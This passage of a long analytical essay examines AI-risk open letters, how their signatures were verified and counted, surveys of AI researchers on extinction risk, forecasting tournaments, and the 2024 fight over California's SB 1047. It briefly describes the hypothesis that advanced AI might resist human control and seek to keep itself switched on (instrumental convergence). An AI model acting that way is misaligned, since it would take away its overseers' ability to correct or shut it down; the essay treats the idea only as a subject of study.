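A university or company email address is better evidence of who signed than a private one, because the institution controls who gets it. But requiring one would exclude many retired professors, and Geoffrey Hinton would have lost his Google address when he left the company.

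Direct contact is much more reliable if staff look up the person's contact details independently, but it is slow. At five minutes per person, checking 30,000 people would take 2,500 hours, well over a year of full-time work. An organiser with a list that long can realistically contact only the prominent signatories. In its notice, FLI claimed direct verification only for names near the top.

A public declaration means readers don't have to trust the organiser. Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal, announced his signature in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter pleading for safer*. Most signatories don't have an institute to announce their signatures.

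The Center for AI Safety used only email or personal contact to verify signatures on its extinction statement two months later, but it had only about 350 names to check at first, which would take less than a week's work at five minutes each. Altman's name was on that list too, and this time he had signed. The organisers of the July 2026 letter from AI company employees had to confirm where people worked as well as who they were.

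### From 1,100 names to 50,000

Reports of how many people signed the pause letter differ widely. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, gave a total of just over 1,100 on 29 March 2023. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* gave more than 1,800 on 31 March, and Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* gave more than 2,000 on 1 April. Yet Akhil (2023), in the *Future of Life Institute Newsletter* of 31 March, invited subscribers to join "over 30,000" people who had already signed.

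These figures are probably all roughly right, because they count different things. The smaller ones match the names the public could see. FLI went on collecting signatures after it stopped displaying them, so 30,000 would include everyone whose signatures were still waiting to be checked. FLI's FAQ page supports this explanation, since FLI claims more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors there, more people than were on the whole list reporters were counting. FLI kept updating that page, though, so it may have added those figures later.

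The largest total comes from two MIT students, Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, who wrote in *Why They're Worried* (2023) that the letter had gathered more than 50,000 signatures in under two months. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) never seems to have accepted that figure. In September 2023, it still gave a total of more than 30,000 in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI*, and by August 2026 the counter on the letter's page had reached only 31,810.

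The most likely explanation is that 50,000 was the number of forms people had submitted before FLI removed duplicates, jokes and unconfirmed addresses. In that case, FLI rejected more than a third of the forms. This is a guess, and the students may have got the number wrong.

FLI's September press release also described the 30,000 signatories as "experts, researchers, industry figures and other leaders". Anyone could fill in the form, so that description can't be true of all of them. Vetting can remove names such as Ja Rule's, but it doesn't make the remaining signatories experts.

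### Researchers in the footnotes

A letter can also use a person's name without their permission by citing their work. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) opens with the claim that "AI systems with human-competitive intelligence can pose profound risks to society and humanity". It says extensive research shows this and cites twelve works in a footnote. They include a book by Tegmark, who runs FLI, and one by Stuart Russell, whom FLI consulted on the draft. The first work listed is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, all four of whom accused the letter of hype.

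Bender also said that FLI had misused the paper. She and her co-authors had warned against rushing to build ever larger language models, which sounds like the letter's own complaint. But she said the harms they described were about concentrated power, oppression, and damage to the natural world and to the supply of reliable information, and had "never been about 'too powerful AI'". Her co-author Margaret Mitchell told Reuters that the letter took questionable ideas for granted and set priorities that suited FLI's supporters. She also objected that nobody could tell what counted as "more powerful than GPT-4".

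Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut agreed with some of the letter, according to BusinessWorld, but objected to how it used her work. FLI had cited a paper in which she and a colleague argued that present-day AI could worsen dangers such as climate change and nuclear war by influencing people's decisions. "AI does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks," she told Reuters.

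Tegmark replied that citing someone "just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence", not the whole letter. That rule is sensible, but these two citations don't meet it, because the sentence is about AI with "human-competitive intelligence". Dori-Hacohen argued that AI can be dangerous without it, and Bender thought such language was hype. FLI could have avoided most of the trouble by deleting those words or moving the two papers to a sentence about existing systems.

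Not all the researchers cited in the footnote shared the complaint. One of them, Dan Hendrycks, told Reuters that he stood by the letter's contents. Russell had signed it, so he presumably didn't mind either.

### Thirty-seven early signatories

Struckman and Kupiec asked early signatories why they had signed, for a paper they were writing for a course at MIT. They chose early signatories because FLI had personally approached hundreds of researchers and industry figures weeks before publishing the letter. They emailed the first hundred whose addresses were public, plus nearly every early signatory with a connection to MIT. They got 37 replies to 143 emails and interviewed 21 signatories. People without time for an interview could fill in a form.

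Almost none of the signatories had much hope of getting a pause. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, didn't believe that any of them expected one. In June, Fortune (2023) reported that Musk, the letter's most famous signatory, hadn't thought anyone would agree to a pause either. Signing without expecting a pause isn't dishonest. Trade unions often ask for a bigger pay rise than they expect to get, and they would still be happy to have it.

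Some replies are harder to defend. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought it made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. One anonymous signatory hadn't read all of it. Benjamin Rosman, who runs a robotics laboratory in South Africa, said that you obviously don't agree with everything in such a document, but "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe".

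They signed anyway because they thought the letter would do some good. Baeza-Yates saw that its famous signatories gave it a chance of making an impact on the public. Vardi liked that technology leaders were saying AI was too important to leave to the free market. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought it gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said that regulators, not a thousand signatures, would make a difference, and he wanted them to pay attention.

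For these people, signing was more like voting than testifying. Someone can vote for a party while disliking half its manifesto, so the vote doesn't show that she agrees with all of it. People who cite eminent scientists' signatures as evidence of danger are treating them as testimony, so their argument is weaker for signatories like Vardi.

Struckman and Kupiec also report that a large majority of the people they heard from did not envision the letter's apocalyptic scenario. "Doomsday is not upon us," Vardi told them. He was worried about phishing emails and about automation taking white-collar jobs. Rosman feared that criminals would clone people's voices to fake kidnappings, and Phillip Isola of MIT was most worried about weapons. Winfield was angry about how technology companies treated the content moderators they hired in poor countries. Gebru had attacked the letter for ignoring almost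 exactly that problem, so the list of signatories did not show how much she and Winfield had in common.

A few signatories did fear extinction. James Koppel, who trains software engineers, was extremely worried about it and argued that nobody should build powerful AI if it had even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, raised the familiar problem of systems that pursue an objective in unforeseen ways, and he later also signed the extinction statement.

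Even Bengio talked mostly about things other than extinction. Vice reported that at a press conference the day after the letter came out in March 2023, he said governments needed the six months to learn how to audit AI systems, and he warned about concentrated power and threats to democracy. Anyone who concluded from his signature that he was mainly worried about extinction would have gone beyond what he told those reporters.

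FLI says openly on its FAQ page that not all signatories "agree with us a hundred percent" and that this is fine. Its staff wrote the letter after consulting Bengio, Russell and the heads of several other organisations. Everyone else first heard of it when FLI asked them to sign, and they could either sign the text as written or decline.

### How far the interviews can be trusted

Struckman and Kupiec call their sample exceptionally small and biased. Only 26% of the people they emailed replied, and MIT was bound to be overrepresented. One of the people they quote, a former Microsoft executive, hadn't signed the letter. The paper has not gone through peer review.

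Timing may also have affected the answers, since most of the conversations took place in late April and early May, after a month of public attacks on the letter. Signatories who had begun to feel embarrassed had good reason to stress their reservations. Those who agreed with every word may also have been less likely to reply, because they had less to explain.

The study can establish little about signatories in general. The students write "almost none" and "a large majority" without giving exact numbers, so this rough calculation assumes that 30 of the 37 people who replied didn't expect a catastrophe. The share of everyone emailed who didn't expect one would then be 21% if all 106 people who never replied did expect one, and 95% if none of them did. The true share could be almost anywhere in between, and the tens of thousands who signed later may have been different again.

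The study is still strong evidence against the claim that everyone on the list feared extinction, since a few clear counterexamples are enough to refute it. Supporters who use counterexamples to rebut the dismissal of extinction risk as science fiction should accept them here too.

### Bruce Schneier and the one-sentence statement

A shorter text ought to make it clearer what a signatory believes. The CAIS statement is only one sentence long, so nobody can justify signing it by agreeing with it overall while disagreeing with most of its sentences.

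The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the statement, but the headlines about extinction surprised him. "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction," he wrote that week. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, he explained that he thought AI posed a risk similar to pandemics and nuclear war, one worth taking seriously without panicking, and that he had understood the statement to mean this.

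That is an odd reading of a sentence that begins with "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI", but CAIS had made it easier to reach. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* pointed out that the preamble was more than twice as long as the statement. In the preamble, CAIS said it wanted to show how many people took "some of advanced AI's most severe risks seriously", which covers many dangers short of extinction. The statement's comparison to pandemics and nuclear war may also have misled him, since most people who fear them don't expect either to kill everyone.

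Schneier is one signatory among hundreds, so his case can't show how common his reading was. But it does show that a reader can't treat the number of signatories as the number of experts who fear extinction. Hinton and Bengio are safer examples of experts with that fear because they have explained at length, in their own words, that they think AI could kill everyone.

Brevity also hides how much the signatories disagree about the risk. A professor who puts the chance of extinction at 0.1% and one who puts it at 50% can both sign the 22-word statement in good conscience. An organiser could learn much more by asking signatories for their own estimates or their reasons, like the comments some employees posted when they signed the July 2026 letter.

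A missing name is even easier to misread. Hinton was frightened of AI but didn't sign the pause letter, partly because he worked at Google and partly because he didn't think a pause would help. According to Fortune, he told NPR that a pause made little sense because "the research will happen in China if it doesn't happen here".

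## Whether the signatories speak for their field

Even if every signatory of an open letter meant exactly what the letter said, the list of signatures would show only how many people agreed. It doesn't show how many people the organisers asked or how many declined, so readers can't work out what percentage of AI researchers the signatories represent.

Suppose two fields have 10,000 researchers each, and 5% (500 people) are worried about extinction in the first and 50% (5,000 people) in the second. An organiser who wants 350 signatures needs 70% of the worried researchers in the first field but only 7% of those in the second. Collecting them is harder in the first field but still possible, because members of a small worried minority probably know each other and answer each other's emails. The published list would therefore look the same whether 5% or 50% of the field was worried.

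A list of signatories sets a minimum for the share of researchers who agree. If 350 of 10,000 researchers sign, at least 3.5% of them agree. The minimum depends on who counts as an AI researcher. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, collected about 21,800 names from one year of publications at six leading AI venues. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, found 165,226 authors of AI-related papers posted online over about four years. Even if all the first 350 signatories of the 2023 extinction statement were AI researchers, they would make up 1.6% of the first group and 0.2% of the second.

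Surveys measure a field's opinion better than signatures do because the people running them choose whom to ask and count how many reply. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) wrote that some people feared superintelligent AI while others considered it science fiction, and that they wanted to find out "what the distribution of opinions actually is". Oren Etzioni's 2016 survey also recorded how many people were asked, but it asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous.

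### What 2,778 AI researchers said in 2023

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the best-known survey in October 2023, five months after the extinction statement came out, and got 2,778 replies. Each respondent received one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. Nearly all respondents also answered a question about the long-run effects of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

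| What respondents gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances causing human extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causing it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances causing it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction, assuming such machines exist | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

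The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very large numbers. A journalist could report the answers to the first question as 5% (the median) or 16% (the mean). Neither figure is a probability of extinction alone, because the first three questions also covered "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which people could survive.

The answers aren't entirely consistent either. Losing control of AI is only one way that AI could kill or disempower everyone, so it can't be more likely than all the ways put together. Yet the median answer was higher among people asked about loss of control, as it was in the 2022 survey. The wording probably explains this, since a danger is easier to imagine when the question describes how it would happen.

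Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. The graduates gave much lower numbers after seeing the odds of other unlikely events. AI researchers are more used to probabilities, but many of those who wrote "5%" may have meant little more than "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

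About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from such machines were more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one. More than half of those asked thought concern about future risks from AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. A researcher can evidently attribute the public's fears to ignorance without considering the danger negligible.

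### The people who didn't answer

AI Impacts emailed 18,459 working addresses and got replies from 15% of them. That response rate is fairly normal for a large survey of specialists, but the 85% who didn't reply may have different opinions.

Thomas Dietterich, the second name on FLI's 2015 letter, read the questions and declined to answer. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and objected that respondents had to assume in some of them that machines will eventually outperform people at everything. Only the last question in the table includes that assumption. The medians for the other three were just as high or higher, so the assumption can't explain the result.

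Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it because the questions didn't specify how extinction would happen. Margaret Mitchell, who had also objected to FLI's use of her research, ignored the invitation because she generally doesn't do extra work for strangers who email her. She suspected that the people who replied were more junior and keener to be heard, and pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. In the 2025 journal version of the survey paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that seniority made little difference to how likely respondents thought an extremely bad outcome was. This partly answers Mitchell, though the survey couldn't measure the views of senior people who ignored the email.

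Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts had taken money from Open Philanthropy and other funders that worry about existential risk from AI. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, defended them in October 2025 in *FAQ* (Grace, 2025). She notes that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", that respondents were offered payment, and that about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Her best evidence is that respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment.

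The median was the same among people with almost no interest in the subject, so it is hard to see how worried activists could have produced it. But this comparison doesn't account for people like Dietterich, who know the subject well and don't take part because they dislike the questions. Grace agrees that such people exist but thinks there are few of them.

Readers who don't trust her can make the least favourable assumption, that nobody who failed to reply would have given extinction a probability of at least 10%. About 1,200 respondents did so across the three extinction questions, which is still almost 7% of everyone AI Impacts reached. Like a count of signatories, this is only a minimum, but it applies to a known group of researchers, who answered anonymously and without first seeing a list of famous names.

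Signatories choose themselves, and self-selection can make a group's views very different from those of its field. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the average answer from an audience at Harvard was 50.5% before the event, about three times the average among AI researchers who were asked nearly the same question. The paper says self-selection probably explains part of the gap, along with small changes to the question and two more years of AI progress.

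### Familiarity and worry

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people with papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and got 111 replies. He asked how well they knew certain ideas and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI.

Their answers formed two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a tool that people can control. They tended to agree that future AI systems won't have goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that the risk of catastrophe is overstated. The rest saw advanced AI as more like an agent that might resist control, and expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself.

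Respondents who knew less about AI safety tended to be in the first cluster. Field asked about "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any goal gives an AI system reason to pursue subgoals such as staying switched on. The usual argument for extinction risk depends on this idea, but 63% of respondents had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Field also asked about "scalable oversight", or ways to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Only 15% of the people who knew that term well agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others.

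Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the arguments than from rejecting them, but his data support this only weakly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Some of that correlation could also arise because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety.

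Fewer than a dozen professional safety researchers could account for some of the pattern. Most of them came from a Cambridge fellowship that Field was also taking part in. They knew the vocabulary, and they disagreed far more strongly than the academics with the claim that people can always turn AI off.

Field also ran a small experiment that counts against his explanation. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts, including Stuart Russell's case for worrying about misaligned AI and a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions barely changed, whichever text people read. If ignorance were the main obstacle, Russell's text should have had some visible effect, though a few pages may be too little to change anyone's mind.

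About 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Supporters of the letters could quote that figure, and opponents could quote the 43% who thought that people overstate those risks. The two views are compatible, and some respondents must have held both.

The other two laureates disagree with Yann LeCun about extinction, but many others share his doubts about current methods. Only 27% of Field's respondents thought existing kinds of machine learning could produce AI that does science better than the best human scientists. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a separate survey of 475 AAAI members in which 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce human-level AI.

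### Surveys published in 2026

The largest survey published in 2026 appears to contradict AI Impacts' findings. O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. When the team asked about AI as a whole, 87% said its benefits equalled or outweighed its risks.

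The paper came out in March 2026, but researchers answered the survey in June and July 2024. The team reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. It analysed 4,260 responses to 99,516 invitations, or about 4%, so nonresponse could have skewed the results even more than in the AI Impacts survey. The team acknowledges that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to reply.

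The two surveys don't really conflict, because their questions were different. Many parents worry most about traffic or bored children on a long drive, but they still fasten the seat belts because they know a fatal crash is possible. Similarly, a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10% and worry more about misinformation, which is already happening.

The 3% also leaves out closely related answers. Another 4% of responses were about keeping AI aligned or under control, and 1% were about people losing their power to machines. Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story" for this reason. Even together, the three categories would be a small minority, and no single worry got more than 11%.

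Either of the two imaginary fields could therefore be the real one, depending on what "worried" means. About half of AI Impacts' respondents gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance, but fewer than 5% of the London team's respondents worried about extinction more than anything else.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a more recent survey, which questioned 272 international experts in three rounds in late 2025. The experts thought that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changed. With practical precautions, five risks remained above 10%, including dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and unemployment and inequality. A catastrophe here could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses, so a bad enough financial crisis would qualify even if it killed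 no one. This broad definition helps explain why the numbers sound much more alarming than AI Impacts'.

The Council on Foreign Relations published a survey of 350 experts in 2026. Their top concerns included labour market disruption, democratic backsliding and regulatory capture by AI companies.

Neither survey provides a newer figure for extinction. Grace wrote in October 2025 that the results of a 2024 AI Impacts survey were "coming soon", but a year later *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) still used the 2023 answers as its benchmark for human experts. The paper put the same question to 241 AI models. These models learned from text that people wrote, including text about these surveys, so their answers are not an independent second opinion.

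All of these answers also predate the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, so they don't show how many researchers it worried or reassured.

### Specialists against trained forecasters

Forecasting is a different skill from AI research. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions. The 169 participants forecast dangers ranging from pandemics to nuclear war and tried to change each other's minds.

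The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median AI specialist gave 3%, and specialists in existential risk gave 4.75%. These figures cover only extinction, so they should be lower than those from AI Impacts. But a reader who trusts forecasting skill more than knowledge of AI has good reason to think the specialists are too worried.

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compares the probabilities each group gave to the AI results that actually occurred.

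| What AI achieved | Specialists' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
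| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve, the superforecasters by more. That should make people trust the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate less, since anyone who expects AI to improve slowly has less reason to fear it this century. The superforecasters also gave only a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that human-level AI exists, while the specialists gave it 9%.

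Across all the questions, though, the specialists and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. The specialists had expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters had expected $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50. A habit of expecting technology to advance quickly would have helped with the AI questions and hurt with that one.

The institute also found that the most accurate participants were neither more nor less worried about the long run than the others, so track records in this tournament didn't support either side. The AI questions with known answers covered only what AI can do, not whether it would harm people.

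Later groups of specialists have also underestimated AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a set of very hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one version of the test. In 2023, AI Impacts' respondents thought AI would need about 22 years to prove theorems worth publishing in the top mathematics journals. Less than three years later, AI was making advances on major open problems.

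Not every group makes this mistake. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined predictions in its survey for 2025 were about right on test scores. But the forecasters overestimated how much the public would care about AI.

### Common, but not a consensus

The surveys support the claim that serious concern about extinction is common among AI researchers, so the signatories are not a fringe of their field. Even on the least favourable assumption about who replied, more than a thousand researchers at leading venues gave extinction or permanent disempowerment at least a 10% chance.

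Whether most researchers are concerned depends on how high a probability counts as concern. In 2023, 58% of AI Impacts' respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, but only 38% gave it at least 10%. Results also vary between surveys. In 2019, the median machine-learning researcher gave such outcomes a 2% chance. In the 2022 survey of language-technology researchers by Michael and colleagues, 36% thought it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. It is fair to say that most researchers who answered AI Impacts' questions didn't consider the danger negligible, but wrong to say that most AI researchers expect extinction or fear it above everything else.

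There is no consensus on how large the danger is. Respondents to the same question gave probabilities ranging from almost zero to very high, and the specialists and superforecasters still disagreed widely after a tournament designed to let them persuade each other.

Researchers agree more about what to do. About 70% of those AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 wanted society to prioritise AI safety research more, up from 49% in 2016. FLI's 2015 letter called for something close to this, so its signatories probably speak for most of their field. It is unclear how many researchers would agree with the 2023 statement that preventing extinction should be a global priority. Over half of respondents called the problem of AI doing exactly what people ask for, instead of what they want, very important or among the most important in the field, but they didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on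 now than other problems in AI. An organiser could measure agreement by asking 1,000 randomly chosen researchers whether they agree with the 22-word statement.

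## Letters on particular bills and on OpenAI's structure, 2024 to 2025

In 2024 some of the scientists who had signed the general warnings began to back specific measures publicly, and other well-known scientists publicly opposed them. A researcher can want society to take AI safety more seriously and still dislike a particular law about it. The biggest fight was over Senate Bill 1047, which the Democrat Scott Wiener introduced in California that February.

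### What SB 1047 required

The bill covered only AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and used a very large amount of computing power. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40*, the political arm of CAIS co-sponsored it, so the group behind the 2023 extinction statement was now promoting a law. Developers of the models it covered would have had to:

- write and follow a safety plan for preventing catastrophes
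- test whether a model could help someone build weapons of mass destruction or attack critical infrastructure
- be able to shut down any model they directly controlled
- hire outside auditors every year
- report safety incidents to the state
- let employees report dangers without retaliation

The bill would have let the state attorney general hold a company liable if its model caused serious harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). This is much more than the annual safety reports Nate Soares remembered. The law firm Covington & Burling called the requirements "sweeping" and thought they would probably have become the de facto national standard.

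The state Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May. In mid-August an Assembly committee softened it by removing a proposed new agency and narrowing the state's power to act before any harm occurred. Several of the harshest criticisms came out before these changes.

### Two godfathers and a godmother

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whom journalists call the "godmother of AI", came out against the bill on 6 August in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm* (Li, 2024). She called it well-meaning but expected it to harm American AI, especially universities, the public sector and small companies, which were already at a disadvantage to the technology giants. She argued that developers can't predict every use of their models, so making them liable for misuse would frighten them into holding back. She also thought programmers wouldn't build on a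 free model if its developer could switch it off at any time. Because universities depend on such models, she expected a "death knell" for academic AI. She further objected that the bill ignored harms such as bias and deepfakes.

The next day Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom and the leaders of the legislature. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), they called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation of this technology". They pointed out that it required no licence and let companies assess their own risks, and complained that dangerous AI systems faced fewer regulations than sandwich shops or hairdressers. They warned of attacks on infrastructure, dangerous weapons and "other forms of catastrophic harm", but didn't mention extinction.

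The four professors also responded to AI investors who had opposed the bill by reviving the claim that the risks were science fiction. If that were true, the professors wrote, companies should have no problem with being accountable for preventing those risks. This is only half right, because liability for a disaster that never happens costs a company very little, but the company would still have to pay for the tests and the auditors.

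Some of Li's objections don't fit the bill that reached the governor. It required companies to be able to shut down only models under their direct control, so they wouldn't have had to shut down a copy that a student had downloaded. Li also conceded that academic models fell below the $100 million threshold, but worried that universities might cross it one day if they got much more money. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus wrote in an open letter to her that her article didn't match his understanding of the bill (Marcus, *Dear Fei-Fei*). Her worry about liability is harder to dismiss. A company that gives a model away can't monitor how people use it, so its lawyers might well advise it to stop releasing models that way.

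Bengio replied to Li in Bengio (2024), an article for *Fortune*. He said he had enormous respect for her work and called the bill a "light touch". A legislator who couldn't judge the arguments would have learned little from the credentials, since both sides included some of the most respected people in the field. Hinton and Bengio disagreed with Li most sharply about how companies and programmers would react to a liability rule, and their prizes had little to do with that question. Lessig, who founded Creative Commons, which writes free copyright licences, probably knew more about it than either laureate.

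TIME pointed out that Li's start-up had funding from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that opposed the bill. That is a reason to check her arguments carefully, but many of her allies had no such tie.

### The academics who wanted a veto

In the same week, AI researchers at seven University of California campuses, the University of Southern California and Stanford signed a statement against the bill. CalChamber (2024), the newsletter of the California Chamber of Commerce, quotes them as calling the bill's benefits "questionable, unscientific, and hypothetical". They doubted that anyone could yet forecast AI risks or measure dangerous capabilities scientifically. Many of the signatories were graduate students and postdocs, who were less well known but would have had to work under the law for longer.

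A later letter, *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*, has 228 entries and is much less impressive as a list of scientists. The first three are Berkeley computer scientists, and Yann LeCun is number 208, but only nine entries give a professor's title. Most of the rest are founders, investors and software engineers. The organisers misspelled Wiener's name, four people appear twice, and six people from one start-up account for nine entries.

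LeCun signed only as a professor at New York University, but he was also the chief AI scientist at Meta, which was lobbying against the bill. Ion Stoica, the first name on the list, appears only as a Berkeley professor, although he had also co-founded the AI company Databricks.

The signatories' comments are more useful than the count. Surya Ganguli of Stanford argued that the state should regulate particular uses of AI and leave developers free to release models. Joseph Gonzalez of Berkeley thought the bill would end the open development that safety research depends on. One supporter of the veto asked Newsom to respect the opposition of "brilliant AI thinkers", so critics of the bill also appealed to authority.

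Stoica predicted in The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) that if SB 1047 passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese ones, would overtake American ones within a year. The bill failed, and Chinese open models took the lead anyway. The four professors' prediction was not much more accurate. They had warned in their letter that removing the bill's measures would look like a clearer mistake "within a year", when more capable systems arrived. The systems arrived, but the break-in at Hugging Face came almost two years after the letter.

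### Which scientists the politicians cited

Members of Congress rarely intervene in state legislation, but several Californian Democrats did so over this bill. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August that his bill was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks". Her letter (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024) cited research by Sayash Kapoor and others to support her claim that there was little evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties.

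Twelve days later Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) told the Assembly's speaker that the amended bill still lacked an evidentiary basis. In their footnotes they name Emily Bender, who had dismissed talk of Skynet the year before, and Deborah Raji, who studies how AI systems fail in practice. They also cite a paper that they say "debunked" reports of emergent capabilities in language models. According to that paper, sudden jumps in ability can be an illusion created by how researchers score tests. It didn't show that the models were any less capable, so it is weak support for rejecting a safety bill.

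Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, also opposed the bill. Fortune (2024) reports that she and her colleagues sided with Li. So the scientists did influence how politicians argued, but the bill's opponents cited scientists of their own.

### What the companies wanted

| Company | Position on SB 1047 | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Against | It would put unrealistic duties on developers of open models |
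| Google | Against | It would make California one of the worst places to develop AI |
| OpenAI | Against | The federal government should make such rules |
| Anthropic | Cautiously in favour, after amendments | Benefits "likely outweigh its costs" |
| xAI | Its founder, Elon Musk, was in favour | Risk to the public |

SB 1047 would have bound the large AI companies that critics accuse of seeking safety rules, while its threshold spared nearly all start-ups. Meta, Google and OpenAI all fought the bill, which suggests that most of the biggest AI companies did not want such rules.

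OpenAI's position is the hardest to reconcile with the simple form of the capture theory. In May 2023 Sam Altman suggested to the US Senate that the government license the most powerful models, which critics often cite as proof that he wanted to shut out competitors. Fifteen months later his company opposed a state bill that included no licensing. OpenAI (2024) told Wiener that weapons risks were a matter for federal agencies, that a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation, and that engineers might leave California. Preferring one national rule is reasonable, but it is also convenient for OpenAI while Congress isn't passing one. Wiener told *Fortune* that the threat to leave was a "tired argument", because the bill applied to anyone doing business in California, wherever they were based.

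Anthropic said it would support the bill only if legislators amended it. After they did, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the new version was about halfway between the original and what it had asked for. Dario Amodei, who signed the letter, expected the rules to affect "larger entities like Anthropic" and largely exempt smaller ones. He also warned that serious misuse of AI could become possible in as little as one to three years, and doubted that Congress would act in time.

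But Anthropic had lobbied to weaken the bill. It wanted the state to punish companies mainly after a disaster, and to leave them free to design their own safety plans until then. It also complained that the whistleblower protections were "overly expansive" and open to abuse. This fits a more modest theory that a company which already has safety plans will support a law requiring them, as long as it can keep writing its own.

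Musk called his support "a tough call", according to KQED. His company, xAI, was behind its rivals and would also have had to comply, so a simple wish to burden competitors doesn't explain his support.

Some opponents still described the bill as regulatory capture. One founder who signed the veto letter called it "an attempt at regulatory capture by powerful monopolies". Employees of Meta, Google and Nvidia signed the same letter. Lofgren and Eshoo argued more subtly that if only a few giant firms had to comply, those firms would have the most influence over how regulators applied the law. That can happen, but the same objection applies to almost any rule that exempts small companies.

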